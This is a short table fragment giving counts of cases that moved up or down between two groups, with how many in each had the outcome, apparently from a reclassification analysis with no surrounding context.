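| Group 1: moved up / moved down | | 0 / 33 (20 with the outcome) |
| Group 2: moved up / moved down | | 33 (7 with the outcome) / 0 |
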